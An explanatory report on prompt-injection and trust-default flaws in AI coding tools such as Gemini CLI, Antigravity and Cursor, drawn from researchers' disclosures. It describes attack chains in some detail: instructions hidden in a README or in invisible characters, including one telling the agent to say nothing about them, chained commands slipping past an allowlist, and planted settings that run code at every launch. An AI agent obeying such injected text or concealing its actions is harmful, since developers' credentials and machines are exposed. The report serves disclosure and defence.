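# Security of AI-Powered IDEs Shortly After Launch

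## What is an AI-powered IDE, and what does it take on trust?

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a program for writing, running and debugging code. An AI-powered IDE is a code editor or command-line coding tool in which a large language model can also read and change the developer's project files, run commands and fetch web pages. Cursor and Google's Antigravity are editors of this kind, while Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal, a text window where developers type commands. Researchers showed that outsiders could exploit several of these products within days of release, two days for Gemini CLI and one for Antigravity. This was possible so soon because of what the products are designed to do and what their designers assumed about the content the products would process.

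### From autocomplete to agent

Early completion tools such as Microsoft's IntelliSense completed a single name or keyword using the contents of the current file. TabNine, around 2018, and later GitHub Copilot learned from public code and suggested whole functions. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, let developers ask for code in plain language and copy the answer into the project. Cursor then let the model read the wider project, so that it could propose coordinated changes to many files. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and describes its last step as the move from writing code to acting on it. Systems such as Devin and Claude Code run a command, read the result and choose the next one. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates the start of this agentic generation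 to 2024.

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model combined with software, often called a harness, that lets it read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages over many steps. Each action the agent can request is called a tool. Products come with built-in tools, and users can add more through MCP servers, which are external programs that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard released in November 2024.

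Jha and colleagues sort the uses of such systems into six levels, according to what the agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve. At levels 0 to 2 (autocomplete, generated fragments, edits across files), a person accepts each piece of text before it becomes part of the project. At level 3, the agent runs commands, tests and package installs while the person supervises, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At level 4, the person reviews only the finished result, and at level 5, the agent starts tasks on its own. The levels describe ways of working, so the same product may be used at level 2 in one session and level 4 in the next. The security risk changes most at level 3, because a bad command may take effect before the developer has a chance to reject it, as they could with a bad suggestion.

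Many of the graphical products are forks of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used editor. A fork is a modified copy that someone else develops separately. Visual Studio Magazine's *What a Difference a VS Code Fork Makes* (2026) compares three of them, Antigravity, Cursor and Windsurf. Amazon's Kiro, covered in the magazine's *Forked Again* (2025), is also a fork. Truell and Asif explain in *Meet the new Cursor* that Cursor's founders chose a fork over an extension because they wanted to shape the whole interface. A fork starts with VS Code's features, including its security features, and its maker can then change them or turn them off.

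Terminal tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source Aider and OpenHands have no editor window. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), they read and modify project files on their own and show the result as a list of changes or terminal output.

Product names change quickly. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on November 30. Flaws that researchers published before then appear under the old name. Google's *An important update* announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and individual subscribers on June 18, 2026, and that Antigravity CLI would replace it. Antigravity now comes as a desktop app, a terminal tool, an editor and a programming library. According to Astrum and Schlangen's *Choosing your surface* (2026), all four run on the same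 harness, so a weakness in it could affect all of them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer downloads a project from a public code-hosting site, opens the folder as a workspace and types "tell me about this project". VS Code's Workspace Trust feature prompts the user to trust the folder and restricts what runs in it until they agree; suppose the developer agrees. Details differ between products, but the vendors' documentation for Claude Code and VS Code describes much the same sequence.

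The harness gathers material to send to the model along with the question. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that VS Code adds relevant files from the open project, information about the user and the files in use, and the definitions of all available tools. Claude Code loads the project's instruction file, a text file with a name such as CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md or AGENTS.md that gives the agent guidance on conventions and procedures. In this example, whoever published the project wrote that file, not the developer. Claude Code also loads notes saved in earlier sessions and the names of tools from connected MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

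Settings files in the project configure the harness directly, without a model interpreting them. Some name programs to start. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that MCP servers listed in a project can start without further confirmation once the user has trusted the folder.

The model will probably first ask to list the files and then open the README, which introduces the project. The harness carries out the request, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may then request another file. If the agent needs the project's bug reports, it can fetch them through an MCP server, and that output is added to the conversation too. After several rounds, the model writes its summary.

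The task requires only reading, but the agent has its other tools available throughout, including those that edit files, run commands and access the web. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and security firms, explains why it is hard to restrict an agent to the tools it needs. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can declare the necessary permissions in advance. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task can change partway through, so nobody can list the right permissions beforehand.

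Unless the user or vendor adds a barrier, the operating system gives the agent's commands the same permissions as the developer's. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any terminal command the user could. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that agents running locally have direct access to system resources, with no container (an isolated environment) around them.

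The developer may well not be asked to approve any step of this request. Vendors use approval prompts, which ask the user to allow an action before it happens, sparingly. GitHub explains that VS Code ran its file-reading tool automatically because a prompt for every step would be tedious. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before file edits and shell commands. In recent versions, though, interactive sessions start in Auto mode, where an automatic classifier reviews most proposed actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking. Users can also keep an allowlist of commands or web domains permitted without asking. Even VS Code's manual setting lets some calls through because of earlier approvals, and Microsoft notes that edits can already be on disk by the time the developer reviews them.

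A sandbox enforces limits on which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, whether or not anyone approved the action. Its coverage can be partial. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, VS Code's sandbox applies to terminal commands but not to the built-in reading and editing tools, and it allows outgoing network traffic until the user configures it otherwise.

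In normal use, the harness usually sends the text it has gathered to a model on the provider's servers, so some of the project leaves the developer's machine. Exfiltration, by contrast, means sending private data from that machine to an outsider.

### Prompt injection

The README could also contain, below the installation notes, a sentence addressed to the agent. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions instead of the user's. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers wording this text neutrally, as though it were one more project requirement. A successful injection makes a chatbot give a bad answer, whereas an agent can carry out the injected instruction.

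Liu and colleagues tested this on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In each trial they loaded a coding-rules file containing hidden instructions, gave the assistant a normal programming task and recorded the commands it executed. Across 314 attacks, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Models have changed a good deal since, so these rates are a poor guide to current products, but the trials show that a hostile file could make an assistant run an attacker's commands during an ordinary task.

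The weakness arises because the model receives instructions and data as one text. A harness labels its material, and in VS Code the system's instructions, the user's question and the output of tools travel as separate messages. But GitHub explains that the service blends them into a single text before the model processes them. The model receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and whether a given stretch counts as an order or as information depends on how the model interprets it. Language models have no equivalent of the prepared statements that solved a similar problem in databases, where attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. Prepared statements send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

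Developers can train a model to give tool output less authority. This gives no guarantee, because persistent attackers have kept finding wordings that get past such training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that model-level defenses can cut successful attacks substantially, but conjectures that such attackers will always evade defenses that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Making the model ignore every instruction it finds in a file would cripple the product, because READMEs legitimately contain instructions, such as how to install the software, and instruction files contain little else. So the agent has to follow some of the text it finds and disregard the rest, often with no reliable sign of who wrote which part.

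### What a developer's machine holds

The privileges that an agent needs to be useful also make the developer's computer worth attacking. The computer typically holds source code, which may belong to an employer or a client, as well as SSH keys, which open servers and code repositories, cloud credentials, and access tokens for other services. An attacker who copies a cloud credential may be able to use the company's systems without accessing the laptop again. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, hijacked assistants searched the file system for SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials, created new user accounts, and scheduled jobs that would keep access open. Remote code execution, in which an outsider's code runs on the developer's machine, is often more serious than data theft alone, because that code can generally do whatever the developer can, including copying data out.

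### Five assumptions

A trust assumption is a belief built into a product that some input, component or person will not cause harm, so that no check is made there. Jha and colleagues locate such assumptions wherever information or authority passes between developer, model, tools, cloud services and outside software, and they observe that material trusted wrongly at one crossing is often trusted again at the next. In the request above, five assumptions matter:

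1. The project is friendly. Whoever wrote the source files, instruction files and settings means the developer no harm.
2. The agent stays within its files. It reads and writes in the workspace, and keys stored elsewhere are out of its reach.
3. Outgoing traffic is harmless. Fetching a page or an image brings something in and carries nothing private out.
4. The user will notice. A person reads the approval prompts and the changes, and stops whatever looks wrong.
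5. The model will refuse. It recognizes a malicious instruction and does not act on it.

These differ in how far software can replace trust with a check. The second and third concern paths and network addresses, which a program can in principle test every time. No program can establish that a project's author is well-meaning, so the product either asks the user or assumes so. The fourth and fifth rest on judgment that can vary from one occasion to the next, one on human judgment and the other on statistical judgment.

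An attacker trying to steal a stored key usually needs several of the assumptions to fail together: a hostile file in the project, a model that follows its instructions, a way to read outside the workspace, a way to send the key out, and nobody stepping in. Some attacks need fewer failures. For example, if a project's settings can start a program directly, it doesn't matter whether the model would refuse.

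Outside researchers report many of these failures. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and delays publication to give the vendor time to fix it. A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay for such reports, under rules that state which flaws qualify. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one software vulnerability, so that vendors, researchers and customers can refer to the same flaw. Many CVEs have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

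## What was found in the first days of Gemini CLI and Google Antigravity?

Google released Gemini CLI on June 25, 2025, and Antigravity on November 18. Within days of each launch, outside researchers reported an attack that started from a project written by someone else and worked with the default settings. In Gemini CLI, a malicious command bypassed the check that should have made the program ask the user. In Antigravity, the attack had the agent plant a file, without running a terminal command, and Antigravity acted on that file every time it started.

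### Gemini CLI and the approved search

Tracebit, a security company that sells decoy credentials for detecting intruders, reported the Gemini CLI flaw to Google on June 27 and published its account on July 28. It traced the attack to three weaknesses: the model followed instructions hidden in project text, the program matched commands loosely against its allowlist, and the display could conceal part of a command. The first two were enough to steal data, and the third kept the user from finding out.

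For the demonstration, the company built a project with two files, a README and a harmless Python script that gave developers a reason to look at the project. The README contained the full text of the GNU General Public License, a long and common software license, with instructions to the agent buried inside it. An experienced engineer recognizes the license after a few words and stops reading, but the model processes the whole file. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google's AI coding assistant*, the buried text also included an instruction not to mention it, so the user got an ordinary description of the project.

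Two of the five assumptions had failed by this point, since the project was hostile and the model did not refuse. But instructions in a file cannot run anything on their own, and Gemini CLI asked for permission before it ran a shell command. The user could also allow the command for the rest of the session, which added it to an allowlist that the program kept in memory and reset at each launch.

The attack used the allowlist in two steps. The agent first asked to run a simple text search of the README for setup instructions. Tracebit expected most users to find this sensible, and many of them to allow further searches in advance, because a first search often misses. The agent then issued a command that began with the same search program but had a hostile command joined to it. A shell, the program that interprets what people type in a terminal, accepts several commands on one line. Gemini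 CLI reduced the whole line to a single "root" command and compared only that with the allowlist, so the line ran without a prompt. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025), an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, traces the error to the two functions that extracted the root command and decided whether to allow it.

This failure falls under the assumption that the user will notice, although the user was not careless. They read a prompt and approved what it described, and the software then applied that approval to a command they had not seen. The attack depended on the user allowing the search for the whole session, an option meant to spare people repeated prompts. A user who approved the search only once should have received a second prompt.

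In the demonstration, the joined command sent the user's environment variables to a remote server. Environment variables are settings that a terminal passes to the programs a user starts from it, and developers often keep access tokens in them. Nothing checked where the command sent its data, so the assumption that outgoing traffic is harmless failed too. The assumption that the agent stays within its files played no part, because the secrets came with the terminal session and the attacker never needed to open a file outside the workspace. Other commands would also have worked, including ones that deleted files or gave the attacker a remote connection to the machine.

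Gemini CLI printed every command it ran, including those it ran without asking, so a user watching closely could have spotted the theft and replaced the stolen credentials. But Tracebit found a way to format the command so that the terminal displayed only its harmless beginning. After two messages from the user, the variables had left the machine and nothing on the screen showed it.

Attacks were also hard to detect afterward. Tracebit found that Gemini CLI's logs seemed to record only what the user had typed, not the model's answers or the commands. To check, a developer would have had to search for injected text in every folder where they had used the tool.

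The company describes the harmless-looking outcome as likely but gives no success rate. The user only had to ask about an unfamiliar project and allow a common search command, as someone might when reviewing an open-source library or a job candidate's submission. The attack needed no special mode, and the user never had to declare that they trusted the code.

### The missing sandbox and the July fix

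Google read a draft of the post and replied that its security model centered on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing". Gemini CLI could run in Docker or Podman containers, or under Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, and it displayed a persistent red warning to anyone who chose not to use a sandbox. Tracebit confirmed that it had tested without a sandbox and that the warning appeared, but pointed out that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default.

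The default mattered because a sandbox would have limited the hostile command even after the approval check failed. Without one, the allowlist check was the only technical barrier between the injected instruction and everything the developer's account could do. How much a sandbox would have helped depends on its configuration. One that passed environment variables through and left the network open would not have stopped this theft, though it could still have kept the command away from SSH keys elsewhere on the disk. The red warning again relied on the user to notice and act.

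Google initially rated the report low severity, then released the fix in version 0.1.14 on July 25, a month after launch. When Tracebit repeated the attack on the new version, Gemini CLI displayed the full hostile command and asked the user to approve the additional programs in it. SC Media reports that Gemini CLI also requested permission for all shell commands in an input, even one that started with an allowed command. The fix corrected the command matching and the display so that users could refuse the hostile command, but it did not stop the injection, since the agent still requested that command.

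Several other people independently found at least the matching flaw that month, so it cannot have been very hard to find. Snyk's July 31 entry lists every version before 0.1.14 as affected but gives no CVE, so an organization that checks its software only against CVE numbers could have missed the problem.

The allowlist needed further work. In October 2025, Google's developers again changed how Gemini CLI handled chained commands in automatic approval. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Gemini CLI ignored the user's allowlist in the mode that approves every action automatically. It ran every tool call, so hostile text in a bug report, for instance, could lead to remote code execution. Version 0.39.1 made Gemini CLI apply the allowlist in that mode too.

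Tracebit also tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and could not reproduce the attack on either. Both parsed commands robustly before comparing them with their allowlists, and their models appeared more resistant to the injected text. Tracebit did not publish how many attempts it made, and its result applies only to this attack chain and the mid-2025 versions. The command-matching flaw was avoidable with the techniques of the time, since two competing products had already avoided it. The evidence that their models were more resistant is weaker, because a different wording might have worked better.

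### Antigravity and the file that ran at every launch

Google (2025) presented Antigravity as a platform on which agents plan, execute and verify complex tasks across the editor, the terminal and the browser. On first launch, the user picked one of four modes, which gave the agent different amounts of freedom. In the default and recommended mode, "Agent-assisted development", the agent made decisions and came back to the user for approval. A separate setting controlled which terminal commands the agent could run without asking. Off allowed only commands on an allowlist, Auto (the default) let the agent decide, and Turbo allowed every command that the user had not specifically blocked.

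The day after the launch, Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, found a way to run code that none of these settings stopped. Its *Forced Descent* (2025) gives the technical details. Its disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), dates the discovery and the report to Google to November 19 and publication to November 25. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits the finding to Aaron Portnoy.

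The attack began with project rules, Antigravity's version of an instruction file, which the program gives to the model with every user message. Mindgard reverse engineered the program's code and found that the texts guiding the agent were ranked in this order: Google's safety policies, the application's built-in prompt, the user's global rules, the project's rules, the tool descriptions and, last, the user's chat messages. If a user downloaded a stranger's project, the stranger's rules therefore ranked above both the guidance on using each tool safely and anything the user typed in chat. The built-in prompt also instructed the model to follow user-defined rules, including project rules, without exception.

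Antigravity makes an unusually strong assumption that the project is friendly. Many agents load instruction files as guidance, but Antigravity's designers made them binding. Mindgard concludes that the flaw is not prompt injection, since the agent was obeying a source that Google had told it to obey. The flaw still fits the definition of prompt injection in the previous section, because the rules came from someone other than the user. The disagreement affects the remedy, because training a model to distrust instructions in source code or web pages would not help with rules that the product presents as authoritative.

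The hostile rule had the agent replace a settings file in Antigravity's global configuration folder. That folder is in the user's home directory, outside any project, and applies to every project the user opens. Among other things, it contains the list of MCP servers, and each entry can specify a program for Antigravity to start. A setting that should have kept the agent out of files beyond the workspace was restrictive by default, but Mindgard found that it had no effect. Google's documentation allowed the agent into the workspace and the application's own folder, but gave the wrong location for that folder. The assumption that the agent would stay within its files failed, although a program could have checked the path before each write.

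Any message set off the attack chain. In the demonstration, the researchers typed a greeting, and the agent replaced the file without asking. Antigravity required confirmation for only some of the ways the agent could change a file. The chat window showed what the agent was doing, so an alert user might have noticed, although the researchers thought an attacker could make it less conspicuous.

Mindgard published the model's reasoning with light redactions, and it gives reason to doubt the assumption that the model will refuse. Nearly all of the reasoning was about reconciling the rule's demands with how the agent's tools worked, since the two conflicted. At one point it described the situation as a possible test of handling contradictory constraints. It never addressed whether a user who had only typed a greeting wanted a settings file replaced. The request also resembled an attack less clearly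 than an instruction to send a password somewhere would have, because copying one settings file over another looks harmless in itself.

At the next launch, Antigravity read the global settings and ran the programs in them before the user had opened a project or decided whether to trust one. The planted program in the demonstration only wrote a marker file as proof, but an attacker's program could have installed ransomware. Mindgard confirmed that the code still ran after a complete uninstall and reinstall, so the user had to find the planted settings and delete them by hand.

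Loading settings automatically makes sense as long as only the user can change them, so this step relied on the agent staying within its files. Once the agent had gone outside them, the attacker no longer needed a malicious project or a model that followed the attacker's instructions. The program would still start every time, even if the user deleted the project and never opened another from the same source.

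Mindgard then tightened the settings one after another:

- the most restrictive mode, "Review-driven development";
- the terminal setting on Off;
- file access outside the workspace disabled;
- the review policy set to request a review.

With all four in place, the attack still worked, and Antigravity did not ask the user to confirm anything. The terminal setting could not have helped, because the agent planted the file without running a command and Antigravity started the program itself. The restriction on file access should have stopped the attack, but it failed. Refusing to trust the project would have kept the agent from planting the file, but the agent then never finished loading, so the user lost the features they had installed the product for.

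It is unclear whether or when Google fixed the flaw. When Mindgard last updated its account, on December 8, 2025, Google had passed the report to the product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. The German trade article *Google Antigravity* (2026) describes a patch as in progress in December 2025, with no date from Google. The AVID entry records no fix. The patch that CyberScoop reported in 2026 was for a different Antigravity flaw, which Pillar Security had found.

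Google later changed related parts of the product. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, version 2.1.1 of June 22, 2026 requires the agent to stop and ask before it touches sensitive folders if the user has turned on strict mode. That kind of check was missing in November 2025, but the reply gives other folders as examples and does not connect the change with the earlier report. The shared settings file remains part of the design. According to Google's Antigravity 2.0 tutorial, the desktop app, the editor and the terminal tool all read one central list of MCP servers. A planted entry there could affect all three if the agent could still write to the list.

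### Rehberger's five findings

On November 25, the same day Mindgard published, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described five more Antigravity flaws in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. He had reported the same weaknesses in May 2025 in Windsurf, an older editor whose code Google had licensed. He built new demonstrations of each for Antigravity but left the attack details out of his post.

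| What Rehberger found | Setting or condition | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text can make the agent download and run an outsider's program | Terminal setting on Auto (the default) | The model will refuse |
| The model follows instructions in characters that the editor does not display | No particular setting | The user will notice |
| The agent can use any tool of a connected MCP server without asking | At least one connected MCP server | The user will notice |
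| The agent can leak secrets by fetching a web address, without asking | Default settings | Outgoing traffic is harmless |
| The agent can leak secrets by displaying an image from an outside server | Default settings | Outgoing traffic is harmless |

All five begin with injected text, so the assumption that the material is friendly fails in each of them as well.

The download finding tests the Auto setting directly. On Auto, the model decides whether a command is safe enough to run without a person's approval. The setting is supposed to let harmless commands through, so a demonstration that opens a calculator proves little. Embrace The Red therefore tested a plainly dangerous action, fetching and running a script from the internet. Models often refused, but Rehberger eventually got both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do it inside Antigravity. He concludes that a model's refusal cannot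 serve as a security boundary. He did not publish a failure rate, so his result does not show how often an average attacker would succeed.

Instructions written in invisible characters do no damage by themselves, but they make the other attacks harder to catch. A developer can read a file line by line, approve it, and still pass hidden instructions to the agent. Rehberger first reported this behavior when Google's chatbot was still named Bard. Google had not addressed it in the Gemini models or their API, so Antigravity and other products built on Gemini inherited it. Rehberger recommended scanning projects for invisible characters automatically, since manual review cannot find them.

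Antigravity had no approval step for MCP tool calls. Users could turn off individual tools, but could not have Antigravity ask before each use of an enabled tool. The potential damage depended on what the connected tools could do. In a demonstration, Embrace The Red hid instructions in a ticket in Linear, a service software teams use to track their work. When the developer asked the agent to load the ticket, the hidden instructions led to the attacker's code running on the developer's machine.

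Rehberger considered letting read-only tools run freely while requiring approval for tools that could destroy data or contact outside services. He was not fully satisfied with this compromise because a read-only tool can still leak what it reads. He preferred to let customers decide how much risk to accept. GitHub Copilot took another approach at the time, showing developers what an MCP tool had returned and letting them decide whether to pass it to the model.

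In both leaks, the agent read a file of secrets inside the open project, so the attacker did not need to bypass any limit on file access. Another researcher, who goes by p1njc70r, independently reported the image leak, and PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows a related theft through the product's browser agent. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, noted that Google already listed data theft and code execution through injection as known issues it was working to fix. He advised developers to assume that theft may succeed and to give coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does little harm.

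Mindgard needed a hostile rule file in the project, but Rehberger's instructions could arrive in ordinary source code or from outside the project, as with the Linear ticket. A developer who opens only their own projects would avoid the rule file but could still load a ticket written by a stranger.

The download attack required the model to take a step that many models identify as dangerous. Rehberger found that slower, more deliberate modes resisted injection better, though not completely. Mindgard's attack required the model only to copy a file, and the dangerous step happened later, when no model was involved.

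The attacks differ most clearly in the settings they depend on. Rehberger advised users to turn off automatic execution and approve terminal commands by hand. This removes the setting his download attack relied on, but it does not affect the MCP tools or either leak. It also does not affect Mindgard's attack, which the company tested with the terminal setting on Off.

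## What does trusting a project folder allow?

Mindgard's attack on Antigravity could begin only after the user had told the editor to trust the project. The trust prompt comes from Workspace Trust, a feature Microsoft added to VS Code in 2021, before the editor had agents. Makers of AI-powered IDEs have since kept the feature, switched it off or written their own version. Their choices determine what a stranger's project can do before the developer types anything.

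### Why VS Code asks about the authors

*Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) explains the feature on behalf of the VS Code team. Contributing to a project usually means running its code, because installing its packages, building it, testing it and debugging it all run code. Some of this happens without a clear request from the developer. For instance, a project can supply its own linter, a program that checks code for errors, and the editor may start it after a small edit.

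Before 2021, the VS Code team and extension makers added a separate permission prompt wherever someone pointed out a danger. Users had to answer several slightly different questions, and no answer covered the whole project. Dias calls this a losing battle. Workspace Trust replaced these prompts with a single question about whether the user trusts the people who wrote the files in the folder. The question is about those people because VS Code cannot determine whether code is malicious, where it came from, or whether the user plans to work on it. The user normally knows whether the code came from an employer, a friend or a stranger.

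Microsoft first tried asking users about trust as late as possible. Folders opened in a restricted state, marked by small icons, and a notification asked about trust only when a tool needed it. In testing, people ignored the notification and few granted trust. Some participants thought they had broken the editor and spent their time troubleshooting. Microsoft therefore chose a large dialog that appeared as soon as the user opened a folder. To make the dialog appear less often, it let users trust a parent folder once and cover everything beneath it.

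A user who declines works in Restricted Mode. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, the current documentation, they can still browse and edit the code. VS Code disables or limits six features:

- AI agents;
- the terminal, because a shell can run project files as it starts;
- tasks, which are scripts the project defines for jobs such as building the software;
- debugging;
- project settings that could name a program to run;
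- extensions whose makers have not declared them safe for untrusted folders.

Restricted Mode cannot contain an extension that is itself malicious, since the extension can ignore it.

### What changes when an agent reads the project

Restricted Mode made an unfamiliar project reasonably safe for a person to inspect, because reading a text file does not execute it. But an agent can act on what it reads. Daniel Imms, a member of the VS Code team, pointed out in an online discussion that a malicious project could now contain only a prompt injection in a plain text file (*VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*, Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). VS Code therefore disables agents in Restricted Mode, and its documentation advises users to review a project for malicious content before trusting it.

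In the example from the first section, a developer opens a downloaded project and types "tell me about this project". In VS Code, the agent cannot answer until the developer has trusted the folder, so the developer has to judge an unfamiliar project without the agent's help.

Microsoft has since changed when VS Code prompts users to trust a folder. GitHub (2026) lists the change among the VS Code releases of June and early July 2026. New folders now open in Restricted Mode with a banner, from which the user can grant trust later. In the February discussion, Imms had doubted that this would ever happen, because he expected it to confuse people. The new design resembles the one that failed in 2021, although a banner across the top of the window is harder to miss than a small icon. It also lets developers look at the files before deciding, which the opening dialog did not.

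### Cursor: no question by default

Cursor inherited Workspace Trust from VS Code but shipped with it switched off. VS Code lets a project set a task to run when someone opens its folder, and with Workspace Trust on, the task waits for the user's consent. In September 2025, Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* showed that in Cursor such a task ran immediately, with the developer's permissions and without a prompt.

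The editor ran the task itself, without involving a model or injected text. Cursor's approval prompts did not stop the attack because they cover actions that the agent requests. Of the five assumptions, only the one that the project is friendly had to be false for the attack to work.

The risk was already publicly known. A year earlier, *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, by the security company Imperva, had shown a related route through a project setting that named a program for the editor to run. Imperva then found that someone had raised the same problem in a public issue in November 2023. A maintainer had replied that Workspace Trust was off in Cursor and that users could enable it.

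Anysphere, Cursor's developer at the time, gave Oasis the same kind of reply. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reports that the company would publish guidance on its position but mentioned no change to the default. Its reason was that Workspace Trust disables the AI features. The October 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* adds that people typically use Cursor for those features, and recommends a basic text editor for projects they do not trust. The September 2026 version gives the same default, reason and advice.

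The reason accurately describes the feature Cursor inherited, since Microsoft also turns agents off in untrusted folders. It is weaker as a defense of the default, because Oasis's attack used an ordinary editor feature, and Cursor could have blocked automatic tasks while leaving the agent on. Other products restrict untrusted folders without turning the agent off. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes how Bob, the company's coding assistant, keeps working in an untrusted folder but ignores the project's settings, connects to none of its MCP servers and asks the user before every tool call, whatever they have approved elsewhere. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar "safe mode". An agent in such a mode can still read injected text, so some risk remains, but the project can no longer start a program just because someone opened it.

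Editor makers' views have also changed. The code editor Zed added a trust mechanism in a release on December 17, 2025 (Zed, 2025). According to Zed's *Worktree Trust*, the editor's restricted mode keeps project settings, tasks and debugging configurations from taking effect. In the February discussion, Imms announced that VS Code planned to change its default for automatic tasks.

Cursor's terminal program, unlike its editor, asks users whether they trust a project folder. In July 2026, Manifold Security found that one feature, meant to keep the agent away from the developer's working copy, ran a setup command from the project before asking. Within three days, Cursor changed the feature to run the command only after the trust question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. Cursor had fixed a similar flaw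 in 2025, five months before it released the feature.

### Antigravity: a question with one useful answer

Google kept the trust question in Antigravity and added a warning that the agent might take unsafe actions because of what the files contained, which could lead to "data exfiltration or data loss". The warning is more specific than a question about authors, but Mindgard considered it too narrow because its own attack let an outsider run any program at every later launch.

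In Antigravity, the agent never finished loading for users who declined to trust a project. Mindgard concluded that trust therefore worked as a condition of using the product rather than as a deliberate grant of permissions.

People who use VS Code mainly for its agent now face a similar choice. Restricted Mode leaves them a usable editor, and the current documentation says that agents will not run, so they at least know what they have given up. Antigravity's endless loading message, by contrast, looked like a malfunction. In Microsoft's 2021 tests, people thought the restricted editor was broken and tried to get it back to normal, which suggests how users respond to an apparent malfunction.

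### Gemini CLI: trust without a user

Companies also run coding agents in headless mode, without a person at the keyboard. They often do this in continuous integration (CI), where servers automatically test and review changes to a project. Many of those changes are pull requests, which are proposed edits. On a public project, they may come from anyone.

In headless mode, Gemini CLI trusted whatever folder it was processing and loaded configuration and environment variables from it. Google acknowledged in its advisory of April 24, 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), that a malicious project could use those variables for remote code execution. The advisory also covers the ignored allowlist described in the previous section. Researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security reported the problems, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* gives the identifier as CVE-2026-12537.

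The flaw scored 10.0, the highest possible. An attacker could exploit it over the network without an account or any action from a user, and could affect systems beyond Gemini CLI. Flaws that require a user to click something score lower, so a design that requires no user action removes one reason for a lower score.

Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI requires explicit trust before loading such files in headless mode, as interactive mode already did. Google described this as a breaking change, because workflows that relied on automatic trust would stop loading their project settings. Operators whose workflows handle only trusted contributions can declare the folder trusted. Those who process strangers' contributions are told to harden the workflow before doing the same. The fix therefore leaves the decision to the operator, who must understand the workflow well enough to make it.

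Gemini CLI's interactive mode had only recently begun asking by default whether to trust a folder. A December 2025 copy of Google's documentation, *Trusted Folders*, still describes folder trust as off unless the user enables it. This is consistent with Tracebit's June 2025 attack, during which no trust prompt appeared.

### What can run after the answer is yes

The cloud security company Wiz found that once a developer trusted a project folder, the extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, started the MCP servers listed in the project's configuration without asking about them. These servers inherited the developer's environment variables, which often included cloud credentials. Wiz reported this on April 20, 2026, and Amazon released a fix on May 12, according to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*. Amazon Q now asks for consent and lets the user review each command before a project's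 server starts. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 8.5 under version 4.0 of CVSS and 7.8 under version 3.

Wiz found no consent prompt and no workspace trust check, but AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the attack required the user to trust the workspace when prompted. The two accounts may be compatible, since VS Code could have shown its general trust prompt while Amazon Q showed none of its own. AWS's account matters more for responsibility, because AWS treated the automatic execution as a vulnerability and fixed it even though, by that account, the user had already trusted the workspace.

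Trusting a project folder can allow the project to run programs before the user types a first request. Much of the research on this has focused on hooks, actions that an agent program runs automatically at set points such as the start of a session. OpenAI's Codex now requires users to review each hook separately, even in a trusted project, and again if its definition changes. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, found that a project could also run programs this early without a hook in both products it tested (Datadog Security Labs, *Before the first prompt*, 2026). In Codex, the project's MCP configuration started a program as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, project settings changed which program ran when Claude Code gathered routine information at startup. Neither route needed a response from the model or the user's approval of a command.

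Codex's review of hooks covers each hook's definition but not the contents of any script the definition refers to. Datadog also doubts that a vendor could solve the problem in Claude Code by listing dangerous settings, because any program can give a setting its own meaning, so the list would always be incomplete. Datadog offers a search for suspicious configuration but warns that an empty result proves nothing.

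### Does clicking "trust" mean accepting the risk?

Vendors often answer that the user agreed. That argument has no basis in two of the three designs above, because Cursor's editor did not prompt the user and Gemini CLI in headless mode had no user to prompt. Where a user did click to agree, the strength of the argument depends on what the dialog disclosed, what the agreement covered and what the user could have known.

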